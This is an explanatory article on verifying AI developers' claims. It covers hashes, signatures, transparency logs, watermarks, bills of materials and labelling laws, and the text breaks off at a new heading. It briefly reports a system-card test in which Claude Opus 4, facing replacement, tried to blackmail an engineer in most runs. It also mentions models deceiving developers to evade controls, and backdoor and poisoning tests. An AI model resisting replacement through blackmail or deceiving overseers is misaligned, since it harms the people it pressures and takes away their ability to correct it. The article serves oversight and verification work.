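# Labels or signed evidence: how to verify claims about AI training and deployment

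## What has to be verified and what a verifier can rely on

Verifying a developer's claim about an AI system means checking it against evidence that does not rest on the developer's word alone. Most such claims currently reach the public as plain text in a press release, a regulatory filing or a model card (a fact sheet the developer publishes with a model). Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that readers have to take a model card at face value, since nothing stops the publisher from lying in it. To remedy this, governments can require developers to mark whatever is risky or synthetic, or they can ask for signed evidence and treat whatever lacks it as unproven.

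### Three claims by one developer

A company that has trained a large language model might make three claims about it. The first is that it trained the model on particular data with a particular amount of computing. The second is that a particular set of weights (the long list of numbers that training produces and that make up the model) is the one the evaluators tested. The third is that a particular output came from the model.

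Many people have a stake in the training claim. A regulator may impose duties only when training uses more than a certain amount of computing. Authors want to know whether their books are in the data, and Meiklejohn and colleagues report a growing number of copyright lawsuits against model makers. Companies that build on the model worry about poisoned data, planted by an attacker to bias the result. A rival government may have signed a treaty that limits training. A lie could spare the developer the duties or the damages or, under a treaty, secure a hidden lead.

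A public example shows why the claim about tested weights needs checking. In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LMArena, a site that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. LMArena later said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to please human voters (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg said it had been relatively easy to tune a version that could be "way at the top", and that the released model had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025). The released model ranked about 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025). Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the submitted model's name, so this was not an outright lie, but it shows that a tested version can rank much higher than the released one.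 If the test were for safety instead of popularity, the same gap would let a developer pass with one model and sell another.

The output claim matters to anyone who pays for a model through an API, which returns answers from the provider's own servers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists what a provider might run instead: a smaller model of the same family, a compressed copy, a fine-tuned variant or another company's model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a seller that charged the official price for GPT-5 while its answers carried the statistical fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a low-cost open model. The claim also matters to readers and newsrooms, who want to know whether a picture or a text came from a model at all.

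Customers can detect some substitutions without the provider's help. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses providers that answer only a fraction of requests with a cheaper model, which no single answer reveals. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and scores how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which shift the whole batch of scores together, so the method corrects for that shift and then counts the answers that are still unusually surprising. On 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. When a provider swapped 10% of answers, an audit of 200 requests detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings,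 the method never detected a 10% swap and detected a 25% swap only 7% of the time. An auditor also needs a copy of the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use the method to check a closed model.

### Signing a weights file

Cryptography offers something firmer than statistics, and a weights file is a convenient thing to try it on.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing a single number in a model's weights changes the hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly build a second file that matches. If evaluators publish the hash of the model they tested, anyone who downloads the released file can compute its hash and confirm that it is the same file. Hashes are poor at recognising banned models, because altering one number gives a model a new hash while leaving its behaviour almost identical. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International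 AI Governance*, treat fingerprints that survive such tampering as a separate and very different problem.

A digital signature shows which key was used to sign a piece of data and that the data has not changed since. The developer keeps a private key secret, publishes the matching public key, and uses the private key to sign the hash of the weights. Anyone can then check the signature with the public key. The signature does not show whether the signed content is true, because a developer can also sign a false model card.

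The public key is just a string of characters, so the verifier needs to know whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that ties a key to a name, and a certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that signs such statements. On the web, CAs sign them for website owners. Sigstore is a signing system for open-source software that Meiklejohn and colleagues adapt to AI models. It runs its own CA, which ties a short-lived key to an online identity after the developer proves control of that identity.

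When a key leaks or a certificate authority (CA) makes a mistake, revocation gives notice that the key or certificate should no longer be trusted. If a thief copies the developer's signing key, revocation protects only people who check for that notice before loading the weights.

A chain of vouching has to end at a root of trust, which is the key, chip or organisation that a verifier must trust before any evidence counts. A browser, for instance, comes with a list of certificate authorities (CAs) that it accepts. Anyone who corrupts a root can make false statements that pass every check built on it.

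A transparency log is a public record that anyone can read. Its operator can add entries, but nobody can alter existing ones without detection. When the developer signs its weights, an entry goes into the log, and short mathematical proofs let outsiders check that the operator has not changed earlier entries. A monitor is a party that reads the log and looks for entries that should not be there, such as a signing the developer never made. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, an entry lets users confirm that they have the same file as everyone else and gives the developer a chance to notice a forgery, but it does not certify that the model is good.

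A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of what software was loaded into it. That statement could include the hash of the model's weights, which would link an answer to a particular file and so support the output claim. The verifier then has to trust the chip and its maker. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain a private key for such purposes, though Harack and colleagues note serious open questions about how well keys inside chips resist attack.

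Few developers use even simple forms of signed evidence. Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, has offered publishers a way to sign their uploads, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies that found signatures on fewer than 2% of models.

Every signature also depends on mathematics that somebody may break. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. However, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that Anthropic had, days earlier, published work that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of the new signature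 standards, but does not break it in practice. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme not yet in production use.

Signed evidence about a training run has to stay reliable for years, because a court may want to check it a decade later. By then, a forger who has broken the signature scheme could produce signatures that look as old as the real ones. Switching to a new algorithm is enough for a website, but it doesn't protect records already signed with the old one. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026) sets out the US plan for replacing vulnerable signature schemes, including those used for code signing. Any archive of AI evidence would probably need a similar plan for re-signing its old records before the old scheme fails.

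### The default rule

Evidence matters only if somebody acts on it. The relying party is whoever can act on a claim or refuse to, such as a browser, a cloud provider, a customer or a regulator.

A negative label marks something as synthetic or risky, so people tend to treat unmarked things as acceptable. A positive attestation is signed evidence that something meets a stated condition, so anything without it counts as unproven. The default rule is what the relying party does when it sees neither a label nor an attestation.

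Labels and signed evidence can use the same technology, but they differ in what a verifier does when they are missing. A developer can sign a warning label, and a log can hold warnings as well as test results. Suppose a cloud provider receives two weights files, one with a signed test report and one with nothing. If it hosts both, the report has changed nothing, and a developer with a bad model can leave the report out. If it refuses the file without a report, that developer has to forge one or corrupt someone who signs them. The provider's rule also determines who is burdened by a missing report, and under refusal that includes honest developers who could not afford the test.

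*The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003), a mock internet standard published on 1 April 2003, is a clear example of a negative label. It uses the one unused bit in each data packet's header to declare the sender's intentions. Attack programs must set this "evil bit" to 1, while benign research scans must leave it at 0. Firewalls must drop every packet with the bit set to 1. If the bit is 0, the receiving computer should assume that the packet is harmless and take no defensive measures. Bellovin concedes, under security considerations, that everything depends on senders setting the bit properly.

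Marcus Ranum, who built early firewalls, argued in 2005 for listing what is allowed rather than what is bad, mostly because the first list is much shorter. *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* puts "Default Permit" first, which is the habit of allowing whatever nobody has specifically blocked. Second is "Enumerating Badness", the attempt to list every threat. An antivirus package of the time recognized about 75,000 viruses, with an estimated 200 to 700 new threats a month, while Ranum's own computer had about 30 legitimate programs. A list of 30 is short enough to keep by hand, and allowing only those programs also blocks new viruses that no list of threats yet contains. For an online bank, Ranum had the system accept only web addresses that matched a complete list of well-formed ones and divert everything else to a locked-down server.

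These arguments carry over to AI only partly. The evil bit is absurd partly because attackers are anonymous and nobody can punish them for leaving it off, whereas a large AI developer can be identified and fined. Ranum's count works only when the list of acceptable things is short. That is roughly true for a regulator reviewing a few dozen frontier models, but not for a social network reviewing billions of images. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, ran into the same limit. Its *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) holds that developers should be responsible for proving that their systems perform as claimed, but calls mandatory certification of all AI systems impractical and records the worry that licensing would protect incumbents.

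### False entries and missing entries

If the developer logs three training runs, each with a valid signature and an accurate description, but carries out a fourth on other chips without logging it, every check on the log will still pass.

A check is sound if false claims do not pass it, and a record is complete if it contains everything that should have been recorded. (Cryptographers use "completeness" differently, to mean that an honest party's true claim always passes.) Better signatures improve soundness, but they don't help a verifier detect a run that was left out of the record, because that run has no signature to examine.

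Harack and colleagues describe the same split in arms control, where a state can easily show inspectors a declared facility but can hardly show that no undeclared one exists. A partial remedy is to count something finite, such as chips. A developer with 10,000 chips has at most 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the signed records account for 7 million, at most 200,000 remain for anything hidden. This calculation depends on an accurate chip count, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge that secret chip production could make the count wrong.

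The training claim is hard to verify completely, because "trained on this data" also means "and on nothing else". Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that developers commit to a dataset in a form that lets them prove later whether a given item was in it. Such a proof can be sound for the committed dataset and still leave open whether the developer used a second one. The claim about tested weights can be checked by comparing two hashes, but the comparison doesn't show how many failed tests went unpublished. Completeness is easiest to enforce for the output claim. A customer who receives every answer can require a signature on each and reject those without one, so the provider gains nothing by leaving some unsigned. A relying party can't do the same with a training run it never hears about.

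### Four adversaries

A careless developer doesn't mean to deceive anyone, but it may ship the wrong file, lose its records, or serve a compressed copy without telling customers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* allows for this kind of unintentional substitution. Either labels or signed evidence can work in this case, as long as the labelling or signing happens automatically.

A dishonest developer knows the truth and benefits from hiding it. It will leave off a label, sign a false statement with its own genuine key, and choose which runs to log. Harack and colleagues borrow the term "covert adversary" for an actor that cheats only when it expects to get away with it. Even an unreliable check is useful against such an actor. An audit that catches a swap 69% of the time has about a 97% chance of catching it at least once in three independent attempts.

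The third adversary is an outsider who hacks the certifier, as intruders did to the Dutch CA DigiNotar in 2011. The developer may be honest and unaware of the attack. The false statement carries a real signature from a trusted organisation, so this is a soundness failure, and a strict default rule does not protect against it. Smaller thefts can have a similar effect. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, any of which might have let a stranger upload a model under someone else's name.

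The last case is a state that controls its own data centres. It can physically attack chips with as much time and equipment as it likes, and it can put up undeclared buildings. Interviews with staff help only a little, since the state can keep witnesses away from inspectors or hire only people it trusts to stay quiet. The relying party here is another government, which can refuse a treaty or a shipment of chips but cannot send in the police. Even a state that is keeping its word may want inspectors kept at a distance, because a rival could use a list of all its chips' locations to target an attack.

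## The case for labelling risky models and synthetic outputs

Most of the transparency rules that governments have written for AI are labelling rules. They apply to companies that a regulator can find and fine, not to spies or hostile states. For those companies, the case for labelling is practical. A developer can put a caption under a picture, a field in a file or a page of test results on its website without buying new chips or admitting inspectors, including for systems already on sale. The label need not reveal how the developer built the model. It also reaches people who will never check a signature, such as someone watching a fake video of a politician, who needs to know that it is fake while it plays.

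Labelling laws also make it illegal for a developer to omit or falsify a required statement. If a leaked email or a former employee contradicts a label two years later, a court can fine the company, even if no software detected a problem at the time.

Some supporters go further and argue that the public is owed labels, a justification that doesn't depend on whether labels help catch criminals. In the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that Europeans have a "right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read.

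### Captions, metadata and watermarks

A visible label is a caption, an icon or a spoken notice. People need no tool to understand it, and a platform can add one without the uploader's help. YouTube has begun to label AI videos automatically, according to *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026). However, anybody can crop out a caption.

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as the date and camera model in a photograph. An image generator can add a signed field stating that the picture is synthetic, usually in a format called C2PA. Software can read this field very easily, but a screenshot of the picture doesn't include it, and text pasted from a chat window has no place to store it.

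A watermark is part of the content. In an image it is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels, and in text it is a slight bias in the choice of words. The watermark stays with the content when people copy it, but they can't see it, so somebody has to run a detector.

### A text watermark, step by step

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described a way to watermark text as a model generates it. A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one at random. Just before each draw, a function uses a secret key and the previous token to sort the vocabulary into two halves, green and red. The sorting looks random, but anyone with the key can repeat it. The provider then raises the chances of the green tokens, for example by doubling the weight of each, and draws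 as usual. The halves are different at the next position, so no word is green everywhere and a reader notices nothing odd.

Suppose the model writes 200 tokens. At 20 places the next token is nearly fixed (after "Barack" it is almost always "Obama"), and about half of those tokens happen to be green. At the other 180 places, suppose green and red are equally likely before the watermark. Doubling the green weight makes the odds two to one, so about 120 of the 180 are green. The passage then contains about 130 green tokens.

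The detector needs the key but neither the model nor the prompt. It recreates the two halves at each position and counts how often the text falls in the green half. Text written without the key does so about half the time, so the expected count over 200 positions is 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. A count of 130 is 4.2 standard deviations above the expected count. About one in 75,000 unmarked texts would score that high by chance.

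Whoever runs the detector has to choose a threshold. Flagging every passage with 117 or more green tokens gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%, so a school that checked 1,000 human-written essays of this length would wrongly flag about ten. Short texts are much harder to classify. With the same share of green, a 40-token passage has 26 green tokens, compared with the 20 expected in human text, and about 4% of human texts would reach that count.

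Editing also weakens the watermark signal, because each replaced word spoils two tests, its own and the next word's. OpenAI's detector uses a different scheme. At a 1% false-alarm target, it catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages, but only 17% after a quarter of the words have changed, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

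SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for images, audio, video and text. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) described the text version in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. The text version does not change the model's probabilities. The model draws several candidate tokens as usual, then selects one through a knockout tournament. In each round, a watermarking key and the last few tokens of text determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate. The candidate with the higher score advances, with ties broken at random, and the final winner appears in the text. The detector recomputes the scores of a text's tokens and averages them. The average is about 0.5 for ordinary text and somewhat higher for watermarked text.

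A single round with two candidates shows the advantage. Suppose the model would write "big" 90% of the time and "large" 10%. If "big" scores higher, it loses only when both draws are "large", so it appears 99% of the time. If "large" scores higher, "big" appears only when both draws are "big", which happens 81% of the time. In the two cases where the scores tie, "big" appears 90% of the time. The four cases are equally likely, so the average is exactly 90%. Under the doubling scheme the average is about 89%, so rarer words become slightly more common.

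Providers will resist a watermark that makes their product worse. Dathathri and colleagues compared nearly 20 million Gemini responses with and without the SynthID watermark and found no significant difference in users' ratings. When Anthropic set out in August 2026 how it would mark Claude's text, using a method built on SynthID, experts rejected claims that watermarks degrade AI writing, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). OpenAI says its own watermark, textGrain, "matched or exceeded" other approaches, including SynthID (The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex*, 2026).

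### What developers report about their models

A label on a model is mostly a document. A system card is longer than a model card and covers the model together with its filters and other safeguards. It reports what the developer's tests found, for example whether the model gives useful help with weapons or tries to deceive its operators. Companies do publish unflattering results. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test set in a fictional office where the model was about to be replaced by a successor. In one version of the test, the model tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs.

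Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will test for and what they will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. California made these frameworks compulsory with SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026. The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those that also have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They can put this summary in a system card. They may black out trade secrets if they describe what kind of material they have withheld and why.

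SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a theft of model weights that leads to someone's injury, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test and in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

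SB 53's most important clause for verification forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows the same pattern for companies of the same size. Its deadline for incident reports is shorter: developers must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred. The state is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The Attorney General can sue over missing reports and false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

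A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer group, so the fine alone would hardly deter anyone, though the risk of being exposed might. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, and they are the people most likely to know that a published summary is false. But the law does not require an outside audit, so a false summary that no insider contradicts will probably go uncorrected.

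### The European marking duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, sets duties for providers and deployers of AI systems. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must give synthetic audio, images, video and text a machine-readable mark and make them detectable as synthetic, as far as technically feasible. Providers must also design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. A deployer uses an AI system professionally, as an advertising agency or a newspaper might. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish to inform people on matters of public interest. They must do so no later than when a person first encounters the content.

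The labelling rules have many exemptions. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists source code, very short strings and content that only machines will process among the outputs that need no mark. A private person who posts a deepfake they made on social media is not a deployer, unless they earn regular income from it. A newspaper can leave AI-written text unlabelled if a knowledgeable person has reviewed its substance and somebody holds editorial responsibility, but a spell-check does not count as review.

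Providers with systems on the market before August 2026 got four more months to add machine-readable marks. According to the amending law on EUR-Lex, the delay was meant to give them time to adapt without disrupting the market. The extension ended on 2 December 2026, as Jarovsky (2026) reported that day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

The Act leaves the choice of technique open. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) specifies which techniques to use. For images, audio, video and document files, a provider that signs the code must normally use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because neither meets all of the Act's requirements alone. Plain text needs only the watermark, and only when it is longer than 200 tokens. The metadata must state whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated.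 Naming the company, the system and the time is optional, and signatories are told to leave out business-sensitive information, so complying discloses very little.

Signatories must also offer a free detector, though they may restrict the one for plain text to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and police, because its results can mislead. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* explains why the company is starting with researchers. A fact-checker currently has to upload a picture to each company's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, according to the news industry standards body IPTC (2026).

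According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed by 18 November 2026, including 103 that signed the part for providers. The signatories include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral, but not Midjourney, ByteDance or DeepSeek. About half of the first 190 were small or recently founded companies, which fits the claim that labels are cheap. It helps that small providers can rely on marks that their model suppliers add.

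A company that does not sign the code must still comply with the Act. It must show by other means that it does, and it may have to compare its measures with the code's and answer more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, while the Commission's AI Office mainly handles systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of €300 million, far more than under SB 53.

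Google signed the EU's transparency code with reservations. Its head of EU public policy, Massin (2026), warned in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that too many overlapping labels and legal notices could make it harder for people to get clear context. Google has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but the worry is reasonable. If a label appears on every second picture, people will probably stop reading it, and it will no longer inform them at the moment of use.

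### China and California

The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025, and the rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Generation services must put a label in each file's metadata that identifies the content as synthetic and gives the provider's name or code and a content number. Where the content could mislead the public, as with cloned voices or generated faces, they must also add a label that people can see or hear. A companion standard lets audio carry the letters "AI" in Morse code. The rules also bind the platforms where content spreads.

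Platforms must then check what users upload. If the metadata identifies a file as synthetic, the platform must tell viewers. If the metadata doesn't but the uploader does, the platform marks the file as possibly synthetic. If neither does but the platform finds traces of AI generation, it marks the file as suspected synthetic. The platform is therefore a relying party that must check unmarked files for traces and warn viewers, but it doesn't have to refuse the upload. The Measures also ban maliciously removing or forging labels, and tools for doing so. They set no fines of their own, and the internet regulator, the police and other agencies enforce them under existing laws.

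California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, covers generative systems with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved its start to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. The provider must put a hidden disclosure in each image, video and audio file the system generates, giving the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier. It must also let users add a visible label and give the public a free detector. These duties don't cover text. A provider that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to keep the hidden disclosure working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it.

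The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels can sue for $5,000 per violation. Each day counts separately, so one continuing violation would cost about $1.8 million over a year. From 1 January 2027, AB 853 also requires large platforms to show users the provenance data they find in a file, and bars them from knowingly stripping it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must give buyers the option of marking real recordings as well, which moves the labelling law a step towards positive attestation.

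### Criminals who will not label

Supporters of labelling accept that criminals will leave the label off. A fraudster can run an open model at home, and the European code asks makers of open-source systems only to tell users in the documentation not to tamper with the marks. But supporters argue that labels are still useful because most synthetic content comes from a few large providers, which have the convenient tools. They also argue that someone who makes a misleading picture in two minutes usually does nothing to hide where it came from.

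Suppose nine in ten synthetic images on a platform come from providers that mark them, and a fifth of those lose the mark before reaching the platform. The platform can still recognise 72% of the synthetic images from their marks alone, and its reviewers can spend their time on the rest. Anyone who deliberately strips a mark will also find it hard to claim later that they didn't know the image was synthetic.

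Labelling can cover a large share of synthetic outputs and still miss some that do serious damage. One unmarked voice clone of a finance director can cost a company millions. The case for labelling is stronger for frontier models. A training run above 10^26 operations takes thousands of chips and a great deal of money, so only a few companies can do one, and regulators know who most of them are.

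Similarly, tax offices collect a large share of income tax because big employers report wages automatically. Smugglers don't file returns, but nobody proposes ending wage reporting for that reason.

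## The case for signed evidence and public logs

Wage reporting works partly because the tax office can compare two records, the employer's and the worker's. When a developer publishes a summary of its own safety tests, readers usually have no second record to compare it with. They can't tell whether the summary describes the model now on sale, and the developer can edit it later. Supporters of signed evidence want developers to make statements that outsiders can check and that the developers can't later deny making.

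*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), published by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sets out the reasoning for signed evidence. People from Google, NVIDIA and Thomson Reuters edited it. A developer writes each claim about a model next to the hash of the model's files and signs the two together. A customer first decides whose claims to accept, then checks the signature and the hash. If a claim turns out to be false, the customer can stop trusting that signer.

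A signed claim identifies the files it describes, so a customer who receives different weights can tell that the claim doesn't apply to them. A model card doesn't allow this check. If the developer publishes the files and its public key, anyone can run it, including a journalist or a rival. If the claim is false, the signed document still shows which key signed it and which files it described. A prosecutor under a law such as SB 53 would still have to prove that the statement was false, but could much more easily prove who made it.

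Programmers already store hashes of the packages they install, and they often ask what a signature would add. According to Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, it adds little on a day when nothing has gone wrong. But a stored hash only shows that a file hasn't changed since the user recorded the hash. If an attacker had swapped the file before then, the hash would match the attacker's version.

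### One model from dataset to gate

Suppose a company is about to train a language model on 100 million documents. It first commits to the dataset by publishing one short value that fixes the contents without revealing them. Meiklejohn and colleagues use a structure called a Merkle tree for this. In its simplest form, the company hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. Changing any document would change the final hash, so the company can't swap documents later without breaking its commitment.

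To prove that a document is in the set, the company supplies the neighbouring hashes on the path from that document to the top. The verifier combines them and checks that the result matches the published value. For 100 million documents, this takes about 27 hashes, or a little under a kilobyte.

Proving that a document is absent is harder, because a missing document has no path. Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore give every possible document its own place in the tree, and the company calculates that place with a secret key. To prove that a document is absent, the company shows that its place is empty and proves that it calculated the place correctly. A novelist could get such a proof about a book without seeing anything else in the dataset. However, the proof covers only an exact copy. If the company's version of the novel has different line breaks, it has a different hash, and the company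 can truthfully prove that the novelist's file is not in the dataset.

Meiklejohn and colleagues look to other methods, such as training inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), to show that the company trained on the committed documents.

During training, the company records what goes into the model in an AI bill of materials, a structured list of the model's components. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) specifies six kinds of training claim for this record: the datasets, the code, the software environment, the main settings, the type of chip, and the details of the run. The settings include the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The run details include the start and end times and a hash of the output. The company signs these claims and ties them to the hash of the finished model, so that nobody can move them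 to another file.

The company has to make this record during training, because nobody can reconstruct it afterwards by repeating the run. Aguirre and Millet (2024) point out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that the same code and data can produce different weights the second time. Repeating a large run would also be extremely expensive.

Next, the company signs the weights with Sigstore. An employee logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft, and the company's computer creates a new key pair. Sigstore issues a certificate for the public key, typically valid for only ten minutes. The computer signs the model's hash and sends the signature, the certificate and the hash to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor returns a proof that the entry is in the log. The company can then delete the private key so that no one can steal it. Users who download the model get the proof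 with it and can check everything offline.

Sigstore's protection depends on that ten-minute limit, and a recently discovered flaw let attackers get around it. Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key for which a single signature matches every message. Combined with the way Sigstore handled timestamps, this let an attacker who had stolen one login token keep signing new files indefinitely. The security company Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day, according to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on 3 December 2026. Users who haven't updated their checking software may still accept the forgeries.

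A model usually comes as a folder containing weights, settings, code and a template that wraps each user's message before it reaches the model. The company should sign all of these files, because an attacker who changes the template can change the model's behaviour without touching the weights. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) published a format in which one signature covers a list of every file's hash. But publishers on open model hubs rarely sign a whole release, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026).

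Finally, a customer wants to use the model. Tan and colleagues propose a promotion gate, which is software that decides whether a file may enter an organisation's training or production systems. The gate reads a second set of six claims, which describe the release: the file's identity, its format, any code inside it, malware scan results, a summary of tests, and the permissions the model needs to run. The gate checks the signatures and runs its own scans. Then it allows the file, blocks it, or quarantines it for a person to examine.

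In their worked example, a team downloads somebody else's model from a public hub. The file is unsigned, and its format lets hidden code run when a program loads it. The gate quarantines the file and records what is missing, so the team can ask the publisher for a signature or convert the file to a safer format. If the organisation has a sandbox (an isolated computer for testing suspicious files), it can load the model there. If the model tries to contact an outside server, the gate may block it.

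The gate counts missing evidence against a model, but it does not refuse every unsigned model. This leniency is probably unavoidable for now. Publishers sign so few models that a strict gate would refuse nearly all of them, and staff would soon find a way around it.

Nobody yet knows how well this gate works. Tan and colleagues describe tests with a compromised software package, malicious files from Hugging Face and models with hidden backdoors, but they report no results. They plan to measure the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule, which could be high even if the gate then let the file through. In November 2026, Mikhalev demonstrated a narrower gate in *AI-BOM at Admission*. A computer cluster read a model's bill of materials and refused the model because of its licence, even though its signature was valid.

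### Who writes the bill of materials

In the chain above, the company writes its own bill of materials, so it can leave out an embarrassing dataset and sign the rest. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to the platform that does the training. The developer uploads the data, the starting model and the settings. The platform then trains the model in an isolated container, hashes all inputs and outputs, and writes the bill of materials. It signs the bill with its own key, so a developer who wants the signature has to accept the platform's list.

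Developers can't run their own code on the platform, because that code could falsify the record. They can choose only from approved procedures, which currently cover simple classification and prediction tasks in TensorFlow, a programming framework. A company that trains frontier models writes much of its own training software and would find these limits unacceptable. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a hardware-protected environment could eventually let users run more of their own code.

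The platform reliably detected changes made to a file after training. It does not detect a dataset that was poisoned before the upload if the files are in a valid format, so it signs an accurate record of training on bad data. Verifiers also have to trust the operator, which holds the only signing key and doesn't yet use a public log. Vandendriessche and colleagues imagine a government consumer protection agency backing such a service, which might reassure a customer in the same country but would hardly convince a rival state.

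Aguirre and Millet designed AICert to avoid this dependence on an operator. It uses a security chip found in most servers to record which software started up and to tie the training inputs to the resulting weights. It worked only for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and as of 2024 no outsider had audited it.

### Who signs models now

The studies that found signatures on fewer than 2% of Hugging Face models looked at an older signing feature, which requires publishers to create a long-term key and keep it safe. Sigstore removes that requirement. One of the studies, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), compared Hugging Face with registries of ordinary software.

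Several large companies have started signing models since then. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. Google (2025) announced plans that April to build signing into training frameworks and the upload process of model hubs, ideally without developers having to change their code. Kaggle, a hub that Google owns, has tried Sigstore signatures in an OpenSSF experiment. IBM released its Granite 4.0 models in October 2025 and signs all versions on Hugging Face, although it still describes the feature as experimental in its *signature verification* instructions.

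These are all big firms signing their own models. Nobody seems to have published a newer count for all of Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether the share has risen much. Ordinary software gives some idea of how slowly signing spreads. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion commits (saved changes to software projects) and found signatures on 17.6% of them. Only about 0.02% of the signed commits used Sigstore or a similar certificate system.

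Whether publishers sign their software seems to depend more on a library's rules than on the tools it offers. Maven Central, the main library for Java, requires a signature on every package, so every publisher signs. PyPI, its counterpart for Python, made signatures optional. Few publishers added them, many of the signatures were impossible to verify, and in 2023 PyPI stopped accepting them. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that PyPI's standard publishing tool now creates signed evidence by default for projects that publish through a verified automatic process. JavaScript's npm library has done much the same since July 2025. A model hub could either require signatures or create them by default. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest signing by default at upload, since publishers have to log in to the hub anyway.

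Signatures are also useful only if somebody checks them. RubyGems, the package library for the Ruby language, has an old signing scheme, but its installer checks signatures only if the user asks it to. In *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Identity-Based Software Signing*, Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) warn that awkward tools can lead people to skip verification.

### Valid signatures on harmful files

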